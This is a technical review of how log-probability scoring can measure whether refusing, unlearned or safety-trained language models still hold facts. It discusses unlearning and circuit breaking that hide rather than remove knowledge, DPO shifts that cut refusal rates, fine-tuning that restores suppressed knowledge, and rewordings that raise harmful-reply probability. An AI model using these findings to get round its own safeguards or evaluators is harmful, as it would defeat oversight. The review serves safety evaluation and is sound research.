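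| Event | Type | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| The general Huo Qubing marches out from Longxi | Real | 9.7 |
| Emperor Taizong sends Li Jing against the Turks | Real | 27.1 |
| A star falls on the capital and turns into a giant | Invented | 21.7 |
| A heavenly being teaches the emperor magic | Invented | 24.7 |
| A phoenix lands on the altar during a real sacrifice at Mount Tai | Half-invented | 19.9 |
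| The admiral Zheng He brings the emperor a telescope | Half-invented | 41.8 |
| Zheng He returns with the art of flying | Half-invented | 133.7 |

The two Zheng He sentences attach different fictions to the same voyage, but one has three times the perplexity of the other. The sentences about the star, the heavenly being and the phoenix all have lower perplexity than the one about Li Jing's real campaign. Omens and heavenly visitors are stock subjects of the old histories, so a model can predict such sentences well from their genre alone. Genre also affected perplexity more than truth did. Nine historical sentences, real and invented, averaged 29, while a broader set of ordinary classical Chinese prompts averaged 229. The difference is eightfold, compared with a factor of 2.4 between invented and real events.

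Chen and colleagues searched the training text to rule out memorised sentences, and found that no complete sentence about a real event appeared more than once. However, the phrase "Huo Qubing marched out from Longxi" appeared 40 times, while phrases about the invented events, such as one about conquering the Arab Empire, never appeared. The search therefore rules out that the model copied whole sentences, but not that it copied the short phrases that state the facts.

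The averages are also of little use for judging a single sentence. Given the spread within each group, and assuming the values follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen invented event would have higher perplexity than a randomly chosen real one about 77% of the time.

The experiment still provides some evidence of knowledge, mostly from models in other languages. Across four sizes of GPT-2, the ratio of the invented events' perplexity to that of the real events grew with model size, from 1.70 to 2.51. In the two smallest Japanese models, the real events had higher perplexity than the invented ones (251.8 against 138.3 in the smallest), although these differences were not statistically significant. The wording of the Japanese sentences may have favoured the invented events, perhaps because real events involve rarer names. If so, the largest Japanese model gave the real events lower average perplexity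 (38.9 against 61.1) despite the wording, which is better evidence of knowledge than the same ratio would be if the wording had favoured the real events. However, this result rests on only 30 sentences per group.

A minimal pair avoids most of these problems. The tester keeps the sentence about Longxi and changes only the name, from Huo Qubing to Gongsun Ao. Gongsun Ao was also a general under the same emperor, and his name also has three characters. The two sentences have the same genre, date and verb, and a neutral opening can correct for any difference in fame. The tester should also reword the original phrase, since it appears so often in the training text.

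### Fluent text about crime

Style can hide a lack of facts more easily in longer text. In *Confusion is the Final Barrier*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) investigated whether language models that produce criminal-sounding text know much about crime. They gave VENOM, a test covering three areas of crime, to GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two sizes of Qwen2.5, all now superseded. They graded the models' written answers and the options they chose, and did not use forced scoring.

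The models' knowledge was patchy. Their answers to open questions contained 17% to 28% of the expected keywords, and they correctly classified 62% to 67% of statements as true or false. The same models wrote well-organised plans for harmless tasks, scoring at least 0.84 out of 1 for completeness. But a model that knows the answer can still get a low keyword score if it refuses or gives a correct paraphrase without the keywords.

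Each multiple-choice question appeared three times, with the four options in a different order each time. The models chose correctly all three times for 48% to 58% of the questions, and at least once for 82% to 84%. Guessing can explain nearly all of the increase, although Yan and colleagues interpret the second figure as a sign of considerable latent knowledge. Suppose a model knows the answers to 55% of the questions and guesses the rest at random. The chance of at least one correct guess in three is 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%, so the model would be right at least once on 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.58 = 81% of the questions.

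Yan and colleagues also tested language models as judges of whether a reply is harmful. They replaced all the real information in harmful replies with false details but kept the malicious tone. In 15 of the 20 combinations of judge and marking instructions, the judge still flagged more than half of these replies as successful harmful answers.

Forced scoring of a whole passage can go wrong in the same way, since a model that has learned the tone will predict most of the words. A tester can check for this by replacing the facts and leaving everything else unchanged, much as Yan and colleagues did. In an encyclopedia entry on the Yongzheng Emperor, for example, the tester could change the dates and the names of his father and his successor, then compare the log-probabilities of the original and changed details. If the true details score no higher than the false ones, the passage's high overall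 probability is not evidence that the model knows the facts.

### Preference training that moves probability elsewhere

Training can also lower the probability of a text without removing its content. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method of preference alignment, aims to increase the difference

ln P(chosen | prompt) − ln P(rejected | prompt)

and this can happen while both replies become less probable. If their log-probabilities start at −2 each and end at −4 and −9, the difference grows from 0 to 5. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call a fall in the probability of the chosen reply likelihood displacement. They produced it in the simplest possible setting, with one prompt and answers of a single token. These are some of the largest falls during training, averaged over ten runs:

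| Model | Preference | Probability of the preferred word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | "yes", and "Yes" with a space before it |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" with a space before it, but also "Yes" |

In the first row, the answer hardly changed. Llama's tokenizer treats "Yes", "yes" and "Yes" with a leading space as different tokens, and probability moved from the first to the other two. A tester who read only the probability of "Yes" would think the model no longer answered yes.

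In the other rows, some probability went to words with a different or opposite meaning. Razin and colleagues trace this to training pairs whose chosen and rejected answers are too similar. The model stores a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. Training on a pair raises a token's log-probability according to how well its vector lines up with the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's, apart from a change that is the same for every token.

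A toy version gives each word one number, with "Yes" at −1, "No" at 1 and "Never" at 2. Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives −1, and multiplying each word's number by that result gives 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". This raises "No" relative to "Never", as intended, but it also raises "Yes" relative to both.

The same effect can weaken refusals. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both the chosen and the rejected reply were refusals, and training the model to favor one over the other moved probability to replies that complied. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the most distinct replies prevented the fall.

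These experiments measured replies that were part of the training data, so they can't show how often displacement affects a fact in a plain-text sentence. The tester can look for a fall in the target's probability alongside a rise in that of other spellings or rewordings. Adding up the probabilities of the different spellings corrects the simplest cases. For the rest, the tester can compare the target and foils in several paraphrases and, if an earlier version of the model is available, check where the probability went. If it went to a foil, adding up spellings won't restore the target's lead.

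### Unlearning that changes only the wording

*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where unlearning appeared to work but had mostly changed the wording. A small Llama model had learned the answer "Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience." Hsiao is one of the invented authors who stand in for people with private information in Lee and colleagues' test. Li and colleagues then applied negative preference optimisation (NPO), a common unlearning method that lowers the probability of unwanted answers. The probability of the original answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06, and a standard measure of word overlap fell from 1.00 to 0.20. But when asked which language she writes in, the model still replied, "She mainly writes in English."

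The probabilities of all possible replies must add up to 1, so lowering the probability of one reply raises that of others. Li and colleagues argue that most of the displaced probability goes to replies that were already likely, which tend to mean the same thing. They call this the squeezing effect.

A single reply is weak evidence, especially since "English" is an easy guess, so the researchers also looked for the effect across the whole test. They sampled many answers from the original model and sorted them by probability. The most probable samples were the closest in meaning to the original answers, and their probability rose when NPO began. After NPO, the model's replies were almost as close in meaning to the original answers as these high-probability samples were, and much closer than the replies of a model retrained without the facts.

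The size of the fall depends partly on which text is scored. The score covered the whole original answer, so a switch from "Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically" to "She mainly" would lower it even if the model remained certain of "English". A tester can avoid this by scoring only the word "English" and comparing it with "Chinese" and "French" after several openings, including "She mainly writes in". If the model is willing to answer, the tester should also read its replies and compare their meaning with that of the original answer. Li and colleagues used another language model for this comparison.

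Unlearning can also produce a low score by damaging the model. After gradient ascent, a cruder method that reverses ordinary training on the unwanted answers, the model replied to a question by repeating the word "always". The probability of the correct answer was 0.00, but so was the probability of almost any sensible text. Scoring control sentences reveals the damage, because their scores collapse too.

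### Disclaimers in the middle of a sentence

A refusal or disclaimer can take probability from the target even when the tester has already supplied half of the sentence. Models that developers have trained to break off partway through a harmful answer, like the one Qi and colleagues made, are the most likely to do this. The table shows hypothetical next-token probabilities after "The Tiananmen Square protests of 1989 began after the death of":

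| Next token | Unaffected model | Model that adds disclaimers | Model with the name suppressed or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a refusal or disclaimer | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| "Hu" | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| "Zhou" | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Everything else | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.63 |

The disclaimers reduce the probability of "Hu" by a factor of five, but "Hu" is still 14 times as probable as "Zhou". Dividing 0.14 by 0.20, the probability not taken up by disclaimers, recovers the original 0.70. The last column has no disclaimer to correct for, and "Zhou" is much more probable than "Hu", so the model either lacks the fact or has learned to avoid the name "Hu".

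To find out why the target's probability is low, the tester lists the most probable tokens at the position where the target should begin. An opening bracket, a dash or the word "I" may mark the start of a disclaimer, and generating a few continuations from that point shows what follows. The model might instead prefer a different phrasing, such as "the death of former party leader Hu Yaobang". If so, adding "former party leader" to the opening should restore the name's probability. If a disclaimer is the cause, the name's probability will often be less affected when the same sentence is given as plain text.

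### Answers that need reasoning

Forced scoring makes the model predict the target immediately, so it can miss answers the model would reach by writing out intermediate steps. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models could recall the separate facts and could usually name the city where Russ's spouse was born when they reasoned in writing first. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance, even though their training had included direct answers to 450 similar questions.

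For two of the models, Balesni and colleagues also used forced scoring to measure the loss on the correct city. It was almost the same as the loss on cities picked at random from the answers to other questions. A tester relying on that score would have found no sign that the models could work out the answer in one written sentence.

One possible explanation is that a network uses its layers in a fixed order. The model has to identify Hay before it can look up her birthplace, and it can't go back if the birthplace is stored in an earlier layer. Balesni and colleagues tried to force the right order by training different layers on different facts, but the models still failed. The failure depends on how a model acquired the facts. Models succeeded when the two facts appeared in the same training document or the same prompt, and often when one of the facts came from pretraining, as in "Who created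 Kevin's favorite programming language?" after learning that Kevin likes Python.

Placing the facts in the prompt doesn't always help. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The prompt gave three people's birth years and said that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them. When a question needed only one stated fact, every model was right at least 99.1% of the time. When it needed two, no model reliably beat the 33.3% that guessing would give. The largest Transformers (the standard design for language models) reached about 50%, but most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text.

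The remedy is to score each step separately. If the model gives high probability to "Hay" as Russ's spouse and to "Showing" as Hay's birthplace, but not to the combined answer, it has both facts but fails to connect them without writing out the intermediate step. High scores on the steps don't prove that the model would connect them in use, so the tester should report the scores for the steps and the combined answer separately.

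Reasoning also helps models recall single facts that don't have to be worked out in steps. Calderon and colleagues found that leading models had to think before they could produce 10% to 20% of the facts in the test. In models designed for reasoning, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the researchers classed as stored but not directly known, but only 5% to 15% of those they classed as not stored. This suggests that thinking mainly helps a model retrieve facts it has already stored. These figures are for written answers, so forced scoring might still rank some of these facts above their foils.

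In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues identify two reasons why this happens. Writing more tokens gives the model more computation before it answers, regardless of their content, and writing down related facts makes the right answer easier to retrieve. When a target scores low, the tester can therefore try putting neutral filler text before the test sentence, or a related fact such as "Zhao Ziyang took over as leader of the Chinese Communist Party in January 1987." The related fact must not give the answer away, so the tester should check it the same way as any other opening. It must also be true, because Gekhman and colleagues found that false intermediate facts made a false final answer more likely.

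If the model can be made to reason first, the tester can score the target after the reasoning, but the model still may not search its memory as well as it could. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that telling reasoning models to think step by step gave small but consistent gains on trivia questions, including 1.1 and 1.3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-20B on two sets. The instruction did not help with mathematics, which suggests that training had already taught the models to reason about mathematics but not to search for facts. A refusing model may also decide to refuse while reasoning, which would lower the target's probability even if the model knows the answer. The tester therefore has to read the reasoning before interpreting a low score.

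## Checking the score against models known to have or lack the knowledge

An average log-probability of −0.7 per token might be high for a sentence about an obscure general and low for one about a famous general, and a different test sentence could raise or lower it. A tester can interpret the number only by scoring the same sentences on reference models known from their training to have or lack the information.

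### Placing a score between two reference models

Suppose a tester scores the same targets on three models of similar size, with these invented results:

| Model | Average log-probability per token | Typical probability per token |
|---|---|---|
| Known to have the facts | −0.4 | 0.67 |
| Tested model, which refuses questions on the subject | −0.7 | 0.50 |
| Known to lack the facts | −3.1 | 0.05 |

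The normalised position is the tested model's distance from the ignorant model, divided by the distance between the two reference models:

position = (−0.7 − (−3.1)) / (−0.4 − (−3.1)) = 2.4 / 2.7 ≈ 0.89

The tested model's predictions are 89% of the way from those of a model that didn't learn the facts to those of a model that did. This suggests that the tested model still has the information it refuses to give.

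The figure doesn't mean that the model knows 89% of the facts. With nine test sentences, the average would be −0.7 if the model matched the knowing model on eight and the ignorant model on one, or if every sentence scored −0.7. Distinguishing these cases requires the individual scores. The percentage also depends on the scale, because the same calculation with the typical probabilities gives 72%. It doesn't measure how likely the model is to write any of this in a conversation.

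A poor choice of reference model can distort the result. If the ignorant model is also weaker in general, part of the 2.7 gap comes from its worse predictions of all names. The three models should therefore score about the same on the control sentences. Using several reference models of each kind also helps, since a second ignorant model that scored −2.3 would change the position from 89% to 84%.

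The position can fall below zero. A model that never learned a name still gives it some probability by guessing, so a tested model that averages −5 gives the name less probability than ignorance would explain. Either training has lowered the name's probability or the model is damaged, and the control sentences would reveal damage.

Testers can easily find a model that has learned a public fact such as Hu Yaobang's death, since a comparable uncensored model will do. A model that hasn't learned it is much harder to find, because nearly every large model's training data covers the Tiananmen protests. For recent events, testers can use an older model whose training data ends before they happened. Testers can also invent facts and train only one of two copies of a model on them.

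### A test of the scores on 60 models

Normalising a score makes it easier to interpret but no more accurate, because it shifts and stretches every model's result in the same way and leaves the models in the same order. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested whether 12 scores used in unlearning research rank models that have the knowledge above models that lack it.

Dorna and colleagues used TOFU, a set of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. No model could have read about these authors during pretraining. The tested facts were the 400 answers about 20 of the authors. They trained 30 versions of a small Llama model (1 billion parameters) on material that included these facts, and 30 on material that did not.

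The models with the knowledge learned the facts from the original questions and answers, from reworded answers or from biographies. The models without it were all trained on facts about the other authors. Some were also trained on wrong answers to the tested questions, and others on biographies of real celebrities. A score that responded only to familiar questions or to the style of a biography would therefore give some wrong results. The models were trained with five learning rates and for two lengths of time.

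The AUC here is the share of the 900 possible pairs of one knowing and one ignorant model (30 × 30) in which the knowing model scores higher, so 0.5 is again chance. In 2026, Lee and colleagues extended the test to 20 scores, including their own, which uses activation patching:

| Score | AUC | Pairs in the wrong order, out of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased probability | 0.707 | about 264 |
| Probability | 0.816 | about 166 |
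| Truth ratio | 0.947 | about 48 |
| Activation patching | 0.971 | about 26 |

"Probability" is the length-normalised probability of the whole answer, and "paraphrased probability" is the same measure for reworded answers. The first three values match the 2025 values to two decimal places. Both studies used the same invented authors, the same type of Llama model and groups built to the same plan, so this match isn't independent confirmation.

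An AUC of 0.816 is disappointing, given that each model's score is an average over hundreds of answers. Averaging removes chance variation between questions but not differences between models. One model may give high probabilities to all fluent answers, while another may have memorized its training sentences so closely that it gives any rewording a low probability. The second problem may explain why paraphrased probability did worst of the four.

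Comparisons within a single model avoid much of this. Another score measures how well a model's average log-probability separates the tested answers from answers about extra invented authors the model has never seen. This score, a systematic version of using control sentences, reached an AUC of 0.902. The truth ratio uses a foil for the comparison instead.

### Truth ratio

The truth ratio is the share of probability that goes to a correct answer when the only alternative is a wrong answer of similar structure:

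truth ratio = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(wrong)]

Both probabilities are length-normalised, and Dorna and colleagues use a reworded version of the correct answer. These invented figures show how the foil helps:

| Model | P(correct) | P(wrong) | Truth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the fact | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| Has the fact, but learned it in other words | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.86 |
| Lacks the fact, but writes fluently | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

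The third model ranks above the second by probability alone. The truth ratio ranks both models that have the knowledge first, because unfamiliar wording lowers the probabilities of correct and wrong answers alike. In the 2025 test, paraphrased probability alone had an AUC of 0.71, and comparing it with a foil raised this to 0.95. This strongly supports using foils, at least with models of this size and invented facts.

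"Truth ratio" has two meanings in the literature. In the original TOFU benchmark, it is the smaller of P(correct)/P(wrong) and P(wrong)/P(correct). That version is highest when the two answers are equally probable, and it can't show which answer is more probable.

### Activation patching

Activation patching looks for the fact inside the model instead of in its output. Lee and colleagues use three versions of one model. The knowing version learned about all the authors, the ignorant version never saw the tested ones, and the tested version is the knowing one after unlearning. The procedure for one fact is as follows:

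1. Run the knowing model on the test sentence and record the log-probability of each target token.
2. Run the ignorant model on the same sentence. Copy its activations at one layer, at the positions that predict the target, into the knowing model. Let the knowing model's remaining layers finish the calculation, and record the average fall in log-probability, Δ₁.
3. Repeat step 2 with activations from the tested model, and call the fall Δ₂.
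4. Divide Δ₂ by Δ₁, counting results below 0 as 0 and results above 1 as 1.
5. Do this for every layer and average the results, giving more weight to layers with a larger Δ₁ and leaving out those where Δ₁ is 0.05 or less.

The score is normalised to run from 0 for full knowledge to 1 for none. A score near 0 means that the knowing model can still recover the fact from the tested model's activations, and a score near 1 means that those activations are no more useful than the ignorant model's.

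One of their examples is a model that had learned to prefer "I don't know" to facts about the tested authors. The target was "historical fiction", one author's genre. At layer 13, copying activations from the ignorant model lowered the target's log-probability by 1.299, and copying them from the tested model lowered it by 0.299, a ratio of 0.23. The score over all layers was 0.209, so most of the information was still recoverable. A simpler method called the logit lens, which converts each layer's activations directly into token probabilities, gave 0.801 and made the fact look mostly erased. Lee and colleagues explain the difference by saying that unlearning changed the form of the activations, so the knowing model's later layers could still use them but a direct conversion could not.

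They also scored models that had learned only some of the tested facts. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama, a model that had missed a tenth of the facts scored 0.153, and one that had missed half scored 0.496. The score is therefore close to the share of facts a model never learned. Testers could check forced scoring the same way, by training models on a quarter, half and three quarters of a set of invented facts to find out what share of facts learned corresponds to a position such as 89%.

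An average can hide large differences between types of fact. Another model trained to reply "I don't know" had an overall score of 0.076, which suggests that almost none of its knowledge was gone. But its score was 0.624 on yes-or-no questions and below 0.05 on each of names, titles and descriptions.

The gap between 0.816 and 0.971 probably overstates the benefit of looking inside a model. Activation patching scores only the words that carry the fact, whereas the probability score covers the entire answer, which dilutes the result. None of the 20 scores was plain forced scoring of the target alone, so we can't tell from this test how well that would have done. The patching score is also calculated using one model that has the knowledge and one that lacks it, while the probability score uses neither. Internal access doesn't guarantee a better result, since the logit lens had an AUC of 0.927,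 below that of the truth ratio.

When no model known to lack the knowledge is available, a tester can skip step 2 and compare models by Δ₂ alone. Across 150 unlearned models, this produced almost the same ranking as the full method, with a rank correlation of 0.994. Δ₂ alone has no fixed scale, however, so it can show which of two models has kept more of the knowledge but not whether either has lost all of it.

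### Scores that change when the model is altered

A good score should also change as expected when someone alters the model. Lee and colleagues tested this on the 150 models they had produced with eight unlearning methods. First they quantized the models, which means storing the weights at lower precision. This adds no information, so the score should stay the same. Then they gave the models one more round of training on the removed facts. The score should rise, but only by as much as it does in a model learning those facts for the first time. If it rises more, the facts were probably still there and the score had missed them.

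| Score | AUC | Stability under quantization | Stability under retraining | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased probability | 0.707 | 0.853 | 0.899 | 0.782 |
| Probability | 0.816 | 0.924 | 0.642 | 0.786 |
| Truth ratio | 0.947 | 0.996 | 0.234 | 0.542 |
| Activation patching | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.900 | 0.951 |

All values range from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The overall figure is a harmonic mean, so a single low value lowers it sharply. The truth ratio drops from second place to last, behind both scores that had much lower AUCs. Paraphrased probability, the worst at separating the models, is about as stable under retraining as activation patching.

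This reversal comes partly from a change in the formula. The 2025 test penalised a score only for rising too much, while the 2026 test also penalises it for changing too little or falling. Under the earlier rule, the truth ratio stayed slightly ahead of probability overall, by 0.73 to 0.72. But it did poorly under retraining in both tests (in 2025, it got 0.43 against 0.70 for probability). Each score was also tested on a different set of models, because both studies checked its stability only on models that it had classed as having lost the facts.

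A high truth ratio is good evidence that a model has a fact, but a low one after unlearning is weak evidence that the fact is gone. The AUC therefore matters more when a model has only learned to refuse, and stability under retraining when a developer claims to have removed knowledge. Neither study included refusing models among the 60 used to calculate AUC, so the AUC might be lower for refusing models.

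### Models trained without the biology text

Invented authors make a clean experiment, but a model learns about them in a short round of extra training, unlike the facts it learns during pretraining. To build reference models for real knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch on 550 billion tokens, then trained others of the same design on the same amount of text after filtering out documents about potentially dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. The computing contract for the project's pretraining came to $476,000, which few testers could afford, but the models are public.

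These are the results for the unfiltered model and the most strictly filtered one. The two biology tests are the cloze and robust subsets of WMDP. Random guessing would score 25% on every test.

| Test | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, cloze | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| Biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% |

The filtered model did no better than guessing on the cloze test, as it should on a valid test of material it never read. On multiple choice, it scored ten points above the 25% expected by chance, even though this subset leaves out the most guessable questions. It scored 49% on the guessable ones. Comparing a refusing model's multiple-choice score with 25% would therefore overestimate its knowledge. The proper baseline for a similar model is about 35%.

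The cloze test also separated the two models more clearly, by 12 points compared with 8. But the unfiltered model scored only 36%, so the test misses a great deal even when a model has read the relevant text. A cloze score slightly above chance can be close to the highest that a model of this kind could realistically get.

The filtered models might have done badly because filtering had removed practice questions as well as facts. To check, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and a less strictly filtered one further on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice questions about other subjects. Both gained about two points on the biology questions, so the gap between them hardly changed. Unfamiliarity with the format was therefore not the main cause of the lower scores.

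The filtered models are good references for WMDP, but their scores may understate their knowledge of related subjects. The researchers drew the filter's word list from a collection of papers that included the sources of the test questions, so the filter was particularly well suited to removing the answers to this test.

The test format also changed which safeguard looked better. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which is further training that scrambles a model's internal activations on an unwanted topic but preserves them elsewhere. Circuit breaking produced lower biology scores on multiple choice, but filtering produced lower scores on the cloze test, possibly because four options full of specialist terms trigger the scrambling more strongly, while a filtered model can still use the options as clues. A tester who used only one format would have drawn the wrong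 conclusion about which models lacked the facts. Further training quickly restored the circuit-broken models' scores but had far less effect on the filtered models, so circuit breaking had mostly hidden what the model knew.

A simpler experiment supported the same conclusion. The researchers wrote 1,000 new questions and supplied a passage containing the answer to each. The filtered models answered well when given the passage, but the circuit-broken models often still failed. Testers can use the same check for harmless facts. If the text before the test sentence states that Hu Yaobang's death set off the protests, a model that only lacked the fact should give his name a high probability. If the probability stays low, something is suppressing the name, and the original low score was not evidence of ignorance. A rise is less informative, because the added text could raise the probability even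 if the model already knew the fact.

### Versions without refusals and further training

Some developers keep a version of a model that they trained to refuse little or nothing. Its written answers can be used to check forced scoring directly. If the facts it states correctly also score well in the refusing version, the probabilities probably reflect knowledge. The check works best when the two versions had the same pretraining and differ only in their refusal training. Developers rarely release these versions, and they don't always explain how they made them.

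If the refusing model's weights are open, a tester can instead train a copy a little further and see what it answers, as in the study of censored Chinese models. The training material must not contain the tested facts, or the model may learn them from it. A reference model that lacks the knowledge should get the same training, because a rise in score that appears in both models can't be due to stored knowledge.

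Further training can also damage the model. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four small chat models on ordinary tasks such as school mathematics and reading comprehension, then asked them 1,840 questions designed to test safety. Some models trained to give one-letter or yes-or-no answers replied to harmful requests with a single character. An automated judge labelled many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that the judge mistook a loss of ability for a loss of safety.

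The same damage could bias forced scoring in the opposite direction. A model that has learned to reply with a letter may give every name a low probability, including names it knows. Control sentences would show this, as would reading a few of the model's replies before trusting any score.

### Reading concepts from inside a refusing model

Internal readouts need reference models too. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) built pairs of models that refuse equally well but have different training histories. They used three sizes of Qwen1.5, an old model family, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. One model in each pair received only safety training, while the other first learned from 1,000 examples of harmful replies and then received the same safety training. After training, both complied with almost none of 320 harmful requests.

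The researchers then converted the models' internal activations into words as the models answered 800 prompts. At each layer and at four points in the reply, they took the 20 most probable words. Another language model, which was not told which version the words came from, counted the words that were relevant to the request and named a harmful goal or a means of achieving it.

The versions with harmful training generally had more such words, especially in the middle and later layers. The difference was small even in the 4-billion-parameter model, where it was largest, at 0.106 words per list of 20, or roughly one extra word in every ten lists. Its size depended on the method of conversion. For one training run of that model, the difference was 0.121 with the main method, 0.052 with a simpler conversion, and 0.302 with a conversion shared by both versions. In the smallest model, the simpler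 conversion showed no difference.

Human reviewers checked 700 of the relevance judgements and confirmed 107 of the 110 words that the judge had marked as explicit hazard terms. This supports the counts, but the method counts concepts, not correct facts. It can find the word "phishing" in a model that could not describe how phishing works. Both versions also started from the same pretrained model, so they shared whatever it had learned in pretraining. Yang and colleagues therefore show that two models with the same refusal rate can differ internally, which is a good reason not to rely on refusal rates. For a question such as whose death set off a protest, forced scoring or a probe trained on correct and incorrect answers is more useful.

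### Reporting results before and after safeguards

A low score on a finished model can mean that the model lacks the knowledge or that its safeguards are working. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an article from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that developers should publish results from before and after they add safeguards. Results from before show how much harm would be possible if the safeguards failed, and results from after show what users can actually get. The article illustrates this with four models that are now out of date. It compares their accuracy on the chemistry questions in WMDP with how often they complied when the same questions were turned into dangerous requests:

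| Model | Accuracy on the questions | Compliance with the requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | below 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | below 15% |

o1 looks as risky as GPT-4o if judged only by accuracy, and no riskier than Gemini 1.5 Pro if judged only by compliance. But o1 answered far more of the questions correctly than Gemini did and would be more dangerous if its safeguards failed. FAR.AI had no access to versions without safeguards, so it used questions mild enough for the finished models to answer. Results on those questions may not reflect how much the models knew about more sensitive chemistry.

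*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, asks developers to state which safeguards were active in each version they tested. If they tested a version without safeguards, they should label it and show its results beside those of the safeguarded model. It also asks them to disclose how much refusals affected the results.

Forced scoring suits this scheme well because evaluators can run the same sentences through the model with and without safeguards, and nobody has to interpret a refusal. A report would give the scores of both versions and of the reference models known to have or lack the knowledge, along with the prompt format and the results on the control sentences. If the two versions score alike, the safeguards changed the model's willingness to answer but left its predictions of the facts largely intact. If the safeguarded version scores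 lower, the training changed those predictions, and that version's score alone would have understated what the original model knew. An outsider with only the finished model can't make this comparison and has to treat its score as a possible underestimate.

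## How often the model would produce the text itself

A target can score well in a test sentence even if users almost never see it, because the tester has already written the opening. To write the whole sentence itself, the model has to produce the opening as well. By the chain rule,

P(opening and target | question) = P(opening | question) × P(target | question, opening)

Suppose a user asks a censored model what set off the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. The model nearly always refuses, so it gives the opening "The Tiananmen Square protests of 1989 began after the death of" a probability of 10⁻⁸. After that opening, it gives "Hu Yaobang" a probability of 0.6. Multiplying these invented figures gives 6 × 10⁻⁹, so about six in every billion replies should begin with this exact sentence. A tester can measure both probabilities with forced scoring by putting the question and the chat markers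 before the sentence. The second probability can't be taken from a plain-text test, because the question may change it.

The product alone can't show what the model knows. A second model might discuss the protests freely without having learned the name. It could give the opening a probability of 10⁻⁴ and the target 0.00006, and the product would also be 6 × 10⁻⁹.

How many times users see the sentence also depends on how often they ask the question. If one conversation in a million includes it, a billion conversations contain about 1,000 replies to it. The expected number of copies of the sentence in those replies is 0.000006.

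### Other wordings

The probability of six in a billion is for one exact wording. The model could also reply "Hu Yaobang's death set off the protests" or "Students had gathered to mourn Hu Yaobang". The probability that it reveals the fact is the sum of the probabilities of all the replies that do so. If there were 10,000 such replies, each as probable as the first, the total would be six in 100,000.

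A model can be much more likely to produce a near copy of a text than an exact one. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, measured how likely models were to reproduce passages from their training data. Llama 1 13B had a probability of 0.143 of continuing one passage of *The Great Gatsby* word for word. When up to five tokens could be added, removed or replaced, the probability was at least 0.716. For some passages, a larger Llama model had zero probability of producing the exact text but a probability above 0.85 of producing a near copy. Some of these near copies differed from the book only in the spacing around a dash.

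With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, replacing up to two tokens in a 50-token passage gives more than a trillion variants, too many to score separately. The researchers kept the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step, then added up the probabilities of the finished ones that were close to the passage. The sum is a minimum for the total probability of all the close variants, and finding it takes about as much computation as generating 20 replies. Paraphrases of a fact differ much more than these near copies do, so the probability of a single sentence is likely to be a larger underestimate for facts than for memorised passages.

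The probability of a harmful reply also depends on how the user words the request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ordinary ways each, with no attempt to trick the tested models. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful reply from the model Phi-4 was 5 × 10⁻¹² with the original wording and 0.0015 with the rewording most likely to produce one. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how a model handles the subject.

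### Sampling settings and filters

Forced scoring normally uses the model's unaltered probabilities, but the software that generates replies often changes them before picking a token. It commonly does this by dividing the model's scores by a number called the temperature before softmax. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, while a temperature of 0.5 squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a refusing model gives "I" a probability of 0.95 and "The" 0.001 at the start of its reply, a temperature of 0.5 lowers the probability of "The" to about one in a million. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so under that setting the model would never begin this reply with "The".

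Another setting, top-*k* sampling, keeps only the *k* most probable tokens at each step. If any token of a sentence falls outside that list, the probability of the sentence is zero. To find how often a service would produce a text, a tester therefore has to apply the service's settings to the token probabilities before multiplying them.

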